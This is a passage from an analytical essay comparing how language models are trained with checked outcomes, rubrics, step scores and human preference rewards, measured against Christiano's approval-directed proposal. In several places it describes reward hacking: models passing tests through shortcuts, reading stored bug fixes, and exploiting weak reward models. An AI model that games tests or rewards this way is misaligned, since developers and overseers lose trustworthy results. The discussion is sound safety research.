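A checked maths answer, like a chat answer, is a single response that gets a single reward, so both kinds of training meet condition (d) and differ only in what judges the response. Condition (a) holds about as well for maths training as for chat training, because the program compares the answer's text with a key and nobody acts on the answer.

The responses can be much longer, however, which gives the model more room to plan. Nvidia raised the limit for Nemotron 3 Super from 49,000 tokens to 64,000, about 160 times the length of a 300-word chat answer.

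Training on long jobs with tools works differently. In the software stage for Nemotron 3 Super, each attempt starts in an isolated copy of a real project with a reported bug. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a fix. A computer then runs the project's tests, and the whole attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia allowed up to 200 turns, so up to 200 actions could share one reward.

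This training fails conditions (a) and (d). The reward depends on the project's final state, which the model has been changing throughout, and every command gets credit for that result. If the model takes a shortcut on turn 12 that makes the tests pass on turn 200, training makes the shortcut more likely, even though an overseer who read turn 12 might have objected at once.

Nvidia found that the final reward sometimes wrongly rewarded or penalized whole attempts, so it ignored unfinished attempts and penalized the specific tokens in which the model wrote a malformed command. The token penalty applies to particular actions, which is a small step back towards rating what the agent does.

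Nvidia also had to stop the model from looking up the answer. The copied projects came with their later history, including the fix that human programmers had eventually made, and a model that read the fix would have passed every test. Nvidia deleted that history so that no recovery command could restore it, and blocked commands that would fetch it from the internet. It doesn't report how often models looked up fixes, so its precautions are better evidence that developers expect this behaviour than of how common it is.

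### Approval given in advance

Suppose an engineer writes tests for the Fibonacci function and would be happy with any program that passes them. We can then predict that she would approve a passing program, and the computer only applies that verdict thousands of times while she does something else. Christiano's overseer was also absent for most decisions and could rate actions that the agent had never taken. On this view, a checker is a way to store a person's approval and apply it later.

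The argument is strongest in mathematics. An overseer who thought for hours about the sum of the primes below 20 would approve only of 77. On a hard problem, an answer key matches her approval on reflection more reliably than a rater with three minutes could. By condition (b), training on checked answers may come closer to the proposal than preference training does.

Nobody judged the particular program the model wrote, but this is also true of most responses in preference training, which only the reward model scores.

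A better objection is that a test result, unlike a reward model's score, doesn't estimate anyone's opinion. A reward model's score estimates which response a person would choose, so it is mistaken if the person would choose otherwise. When the Fibonacci trick passes, the test has worked exactly as the engineer wrote it, yet she would reject the program on sight. She approved of the description "programs that pass these tests" while imagining honest attempts. The 2014 rule uses her judgment of the action itself, including actions she never imagined.

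Stored approval therefore matches actual approval when the designer would accept every way of passing the test. This is nearly true of a short problem with one right answer, if she cares only about the answer. It is much less true of a 200-turn computer task, which a model can complete in ways no test writer foresaw.

Developers try to narrow this gap by also specifying what they disapprove of. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the basic reward for a task with tools is the share c of required criteria that the attempt meets, minus a penalty for forbidden content. An attempt with an unrequested side effect gets 0.25c − 0.25 instead. If the model tries to access the system that runs the exercise, it gets −0.25 whatever else it has done. So a clean attempt that meets one of ten criteria scores 0.1, while one that meets all ten but also deletes an unrelated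 file scores 0.

These penalties make the reward depend on how the model got its result, as an overseer's rating would. But each covers only a kind of behaviour a designer had already thought of.

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, so developers also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of an evaluator's scores on each criterion. Suppose a rubric for a letter of complaint gives 0.5 for naming the fault, 0.3 for asking for a refund and 0.2 for politeness. A letter that does all three gets full marks even if it also threatens the shopkeeper, unless the evaluator counts the threat as impolite. The survey describes reward hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric, which is only an estimate of what people want.

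Rubrics are close to reward models, since the evaluator is often an AI model reading the response. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) goes further and has a language model reason before scoring every kind of task, including those with no checkable answer. Such a judge can lower the score for something that no criterion mentions, but the model being trained can learn to mislead it.

### Scores for the steps of reasoning

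Process feedback scores the steps of a model's reasoning, with or without its final answer. It seems closer to approval-direction because each step is judged separately, but whether it is depends on where the scores come from.

Developers can calculate scores for individual steps from final outcomes. They take a partial solution, have the model finish it many times and count how many of the final answers are correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time from the start. The success rate is 70% after its first step, 60% after its second and 100% after its third, which completes a correct answer. If each step's score is the change in the success rate, the three steps get +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4.

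This change in success rate is the step's advantage, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that it is an optimal reward for individual steps. The raw success rate after each step is not an optimal reward, because a model could collect 0.7 repeatedly by adding idle sentences that leave its chances unchanged.

The three scores add up to 0.6, which is the final result, 1, minus the starting rate, 0.4. Successive changes always add up this way, so for a given problem, the total scores rank attempts in the same order as the final check. The scores help the algorithm credit the right step, but they add no judgement beyond that check.

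Suppose an agent repairing software has a 10% chance of success, then opens a file that contains the stored solution. Its chance rises to nearly 100%, so this step scores about +0.9, probably the best score in the whole attempt. If the agent had asked an overseer whether to open the file, the overseer would have said no. Scoring steps by outcomes is therefore not approval-direction. It resembles the MONA loan experiment in which approval was based on the final decision and the reward hacking returned.

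People can also label steps without knowing how the solution ends. If training credits each step only with its own label, this method meets conditions (a) and (d) and comes closer to Christiano's scheme than rating whole chat answers does. It is expensive, though, and someone has to divide the reasoning into steps. Wang and colleagues point out that systems often learn this division for one kind of task, and that it may not carry over to others.

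The main theorem of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* weakens the usual practical argument for checking each step. Under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible steps, the extra data needed to learn from final results alone grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially. Many researchers had thought this kind of learning must be fundamentally harder, since one reward has to be shared over a long chain of steps. A polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 200-step job could need 40,000 times as much data.

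The theorem also measures success by the final reward, so it doesn't cover cases where that reward is wrong. An overseer's opinion of each step would matter most in those cases.

Judging the reasoning directly has had some benefits in experiments. Wang and colleagues automatically scored reasoning for its confidence, relevance to the question and coherence, without using the correct answer. On a benchmark of preference judgements, they chose the attempt with the highest combined score and checked its answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67% to 79%, but the stronger Qwen3-8B improved only from 84.9% to 85.7%. Training Llama on pairs of attempts that differed in these scores raised its results on a mathematics test by 8.8 points. Models trained this way also did better than models trained on pairs of right and wrong answers.

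Nearly all of the gain in the selection test came from the coherence score, which a reward model supplied. Llama reached 78.55% with coherence alone and 78.57% with the combination. The experiment therefore supports something close to preference training applied to reasoning. This may improve accuracy, but it goes against OpenAI's rule that graders shouldn't see the chain of thought.

Training that leaves the reasoning alone may produce reasoning that has little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affected its answer and whether the reasoning could be verified. On some tasks, both measures were low at the end of outcome-based training, and training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy by about as much. So a correct answer doesn't show that the model reached it through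 the reasoning it wrote.

Some training on long jobs already rewards single turns. Nvidia used PivotRL in training Nemotron 3 Super. The method starts from recorded expert attempts, usually by another AI model, picks out turns where the model in training is unsure of its next action, and rewards it for choosing an action similar to the expert's. The model doesn't have to finish the job, and no later result changes the reward. By conditions (a) and (d), this is closer to Christiano's proposal than end-to-end training on tests, although it judges actions by what an expert did rather than by what an overseer would think of the alternatives.

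### What developers kept

Karpathy's August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL* is one source of the idea that rewards based on checked outcomes would replace human preferences. He imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would compare pairs of board positions and choose the one they liked better, and perhaps 100,000 comparisons would train a reward model, which he called a "vibe check". He expected this to fail because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning, and because the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model overrated by accident. He wrote that chat models could similarly end up answering "The the the the the the" because the reward model happened to score that highly, so developers had to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

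He still considered RLHF useful on balance. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several, so they can supervise a model better by rating its answers than by writing examples.

In December 2025, after the success of DeepSeek-R1, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described outcome-based training as the new major stage "to add to this mix", after pretraining, training on written examples and RLHF. Karpathy called the earlier fine-tuning stages thin and short, and said that developers could train for much longer on checked rewards because models can't game them. Nvidia's efforts to hide the fixes from its models suggest that this last claim was too strong for long tasks. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he also called reinforcement learning's reward functions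 "super sus", although he expected the use of reinforcement learning to keep growing.

Developers' technical reports show what happened to preference training. Besides the reports on GLM-5 and the two Nemotron models, they include Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) on a model that handles images and text, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) from the programming-tools company JetBrains.

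| Model | Checked rewards | Preference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | First reinforcement learning stage | Separate RLHF stage afterwards |
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | First stage, on verifiable tasks | 300 rounds of RLHF afterwards, on open-ended tasks |
| *GLM-5* | Stages for reasoning and for long jobs | Learned reward models, mixed with fixed rules in a later general stage |
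| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 21 environments together, then software repair | Mixed into the first stage, with a separate RLHF stage afterwards |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | The only reinforcement learning stage | None |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | One stage across all environments | RLHF for specialist models that the main model then learned to match |

Only JetBrains left preference rewards out, because every prompt in its training data had an unambiguous automatic check and a reward model would have added noise for no benefit. The other developers kept a nontrivial amount of preference training for open-ended requests. StepFun, for example, ran 300 rounds with 512 prompts each and 8 responses per prompt, which comes to about 1.2 million scored responses.

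Nvidia put more effort into its reward models as its policies improved. It found that larger and more capable policies were increasingly likely to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, especially a smaller one, so it built the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra from Ultra itself. This reward model compares two responses and can follow written principles, which developers change between rounds without retraining it. Nvidia also added RLHF data when it trained its instruction-following specialist model, to keep that model from collapsing into odd behaviour or overfitting to its training tasks.

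Human preferences shape the finished model less directly than they did in InstructGPT. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia trained the reward model partly on votes from Chatbot Arena. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it used a reward model of this kind to train a specialist chat model, then trained the main model to match the specialist's probabilities token by token.

All six reports describe open-weight models, and the largest American companies publish less about their training. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that the company was still adding signals from users' clicks to its rewards in April 2025. Lambert also says in his lecture that separating human preferences cleanly from checked results is useful for teaching but rare in practice, because developers now mix several kinds of reward.

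The third premise is more accurate for particular subjects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible, and says its own tasks were chosen partly because a program could check them. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy attributed the dramatic progress in programming to its checkable rewards and its value to business customers, and contrasted it with writing, which is much harder to judge. Developers have moved much of their training to tasks that a computer can check, but people's preferences, usually through a reward model, still shape how chat models answer a question about, for example, a carpet stain.
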